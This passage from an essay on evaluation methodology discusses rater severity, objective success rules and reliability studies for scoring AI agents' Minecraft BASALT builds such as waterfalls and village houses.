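ln[P(pass) / P(fail)] = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion.

If a house has a quality of 1 and a criterion has a difficulty of 0, a lenient rater with a severity of −1 passes the house 88% of the time, and a strict rater with a severity of 1 passes it 50% of the time. A pass from the strict rater is better evidence that the house is good, so it raises the model's estimate of the house's quality more than a pass from the lenient rater does.

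This works only if raters judge some of the same houses, or are linked through others who do. Otherwise nobody can distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to get bad houses. The standard model also treats a rater's severity as constant across houses and throughout the study, which the evidence on drift contradicts. And it places all houses on a single scale of quality, so it can't represent a rater who cares about harm where others care about style. Analysts can look for ratings that fit the model badly, but a poor fit doesn't show whether the rater was careless or had different priorities.

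Correcting for raters' severity may help modestly. In the invented waterfall scores, removing severity entirely would raise one rater's reliability only from 0.30 to 0.35, so reaching 0.80 would take eight raters instead of ten. That would save about $10 per waterfall, but raters would still differ in taste. If raters were trained like those who scored trainee doctors, there might be almost no severity left to correct.

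### Replacing "beautiful" with "in view"

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by asking an easier question. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the BASALT tasks to test Mirror, a program that generates a video of what a good player might do next and learns to reproduce it in the game. They quote a version of the waterfall instructions and underline "beautiful", "aesthetic" and "nice", but they count an attempt as a success if the player places the water and has the waterfall in view in the final frame, regardless of how it looks.

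They acknowledge that the original criteria are deliberately fuzzy, and say they used objective ones "for fairness". This is a good reason, because they were comparing Mirror with nine other programs, and a panel of raters might have favoured one for the way it moved or become stricter between one program and the next. A rule about water and the final frame leaves little room for either problem. It also produces a success rate, whereas a ranking from pairwise comparisons can't show whether anyone completed the task.

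Making judgements more reliable can make them less valid. The table shows the new success rates beside the scores human raters gave in 2022. The scales differ, so only the patterns can be compared.

| Player | Waterfall, success rate | Waterfall, 2022 score | House, success rate | House, 2022 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 100% | 1.94 and 2.42 | 100% | 2.28 and 2.34 |
| GoUp | 36% | 1.21 | 91% | 1.11 |
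| Mirror | 36% | not rated | 0% | not rated |

GoUp's success rate at building houses is almost as high as people's, but the 2022 raters placed GoUp about halfway between the human experts and the next-best program. In their account of the evaluation, Ryu and colleagues define success for the cave and the waterfall but not for the house, so it is unclear which qualities the 91% success rate doesn't measure.

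GoUp and Mirror tie on the waterfall at 36%. With 11 starting points, that presumably means four successes each, and the 95% confidence interval for either program runs from about 11% to 69%. Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's waterfalls as diverse and similar to those that people make. That may well be true, but Mirror's success rate can't support it, because the rate would be the same however good or bad the four waterfalls looked.

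The new rule can also be stricter than human raters. In 2022, raters found that GoUp created waterfalls at close to the human rate, but it succeeds much less often than people under the new rule, which also requires the waterfall to be in view at the end. Ryu and colleagues explain that GoUp sometimes placed the water and then froze underneath it. The rule is right to fail those attempts.

Even a rule this concrete involves choices. For Mirror, reaching the time limit counts as taking the picture, so it can succeed if it happens to be facing the waterfall when time runs out. Milani and colleagues counted that outcome as a failure when they classified their recordings of human players.

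Ryu and colleagues' rule closely matches the two direct questions about waterfalls on the 2022 form, but drops the questions about location and picture quality. Milani and colleagues require human raters for the final evaluation in their guidelines for the benchmark. They doubt that anyone could consistently score a single program that completes only part of a task. The rule solves that problem by giving no credit for partial completion.

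Researchers could use both methods by applying the rule first and then asking people to compare only the waterfalls that pass. Four waterfalls from Mirror and four from GoUp make 16 pairs, and five raters could judge all of them for about $390. This comparison would at least concern beauty, but many of the pairs would show different mountains, which might influence the raters, and eight waterfalls are too few to settle which program is better.

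### A minimum reliability study

An organiser can measure how well raters agree about village houses before relying on their scores. A reasonable minimum is 60 houses and five raters, with each rater scoring every house once and 22 of them again later. That makes 410 ratings, which would cost about $2,000 and take 35 hours at the 2022 rates.

The houses should come from several programs and some human players, and vary in quality, with plenty that are neither excellent nor hopeless. The organiser should choose them before anyone scores them, and report attempts that produced no building separately, because easy agreement about those would inflate the result.

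Raters should work alone from the same written instructions and see the houses in different random orders. They shouldn't know who or what built each house. Removing names may not be enough if jerky movement shows that the builder is a program. In that case, raters could see still pictures of the finished house for every question except the one about harm.

The repeated houses show how much of the disagreement comes from raters giving different scores the second time. The number 22 comes from *Validation of the modified Fresno Test*, in which two raters rescored 22 randomly chosen tests after two weeks, without seeing their earlier scores. The researchers had calculated that 22 tests would give them an 80% chance of showing that reliability was above 0.50 if it was really 0.80.

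The report should give a separate reliability coefficient for each criterion. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored chatbots' answers to questions about back surgery. One rater's scores had a reliability of 0.52 for quality but only 0.15 for relevance. Averaging all three raters' scores raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.35. A single coefficient for the whole form would have hidden that the relevance scores mostly reflected who was rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability for relevance to 0.80 would take 22 raters.

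For each criterion, a study should report the reliability of one rater and the reliability of the raters' average, each with an uncertainty interval. If the reliability of one rater is 0.30, the interval from a study of this size would run from roughly 0.18 to 0.42. Doubling the number of houses would narrow it only to between 0.21 and 0.39.

A bootstrap can supply the interval if it resamples whole houses and keeps each house's scores together. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* describes this procedure for three raters and 132 answers, with 5,000 resamples. The interval accounts for chance in which houses were studied, but not in which people rated them. Recalculating with one rater left out at a time gives some idea of how much the result depends on a single person.

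Finally, the organiser should publish the raw ratings, with one row per score listing the house, rater, date and criterion. A reader who thinks harm should count for more than style can then change the weights and see whether a different house wins.
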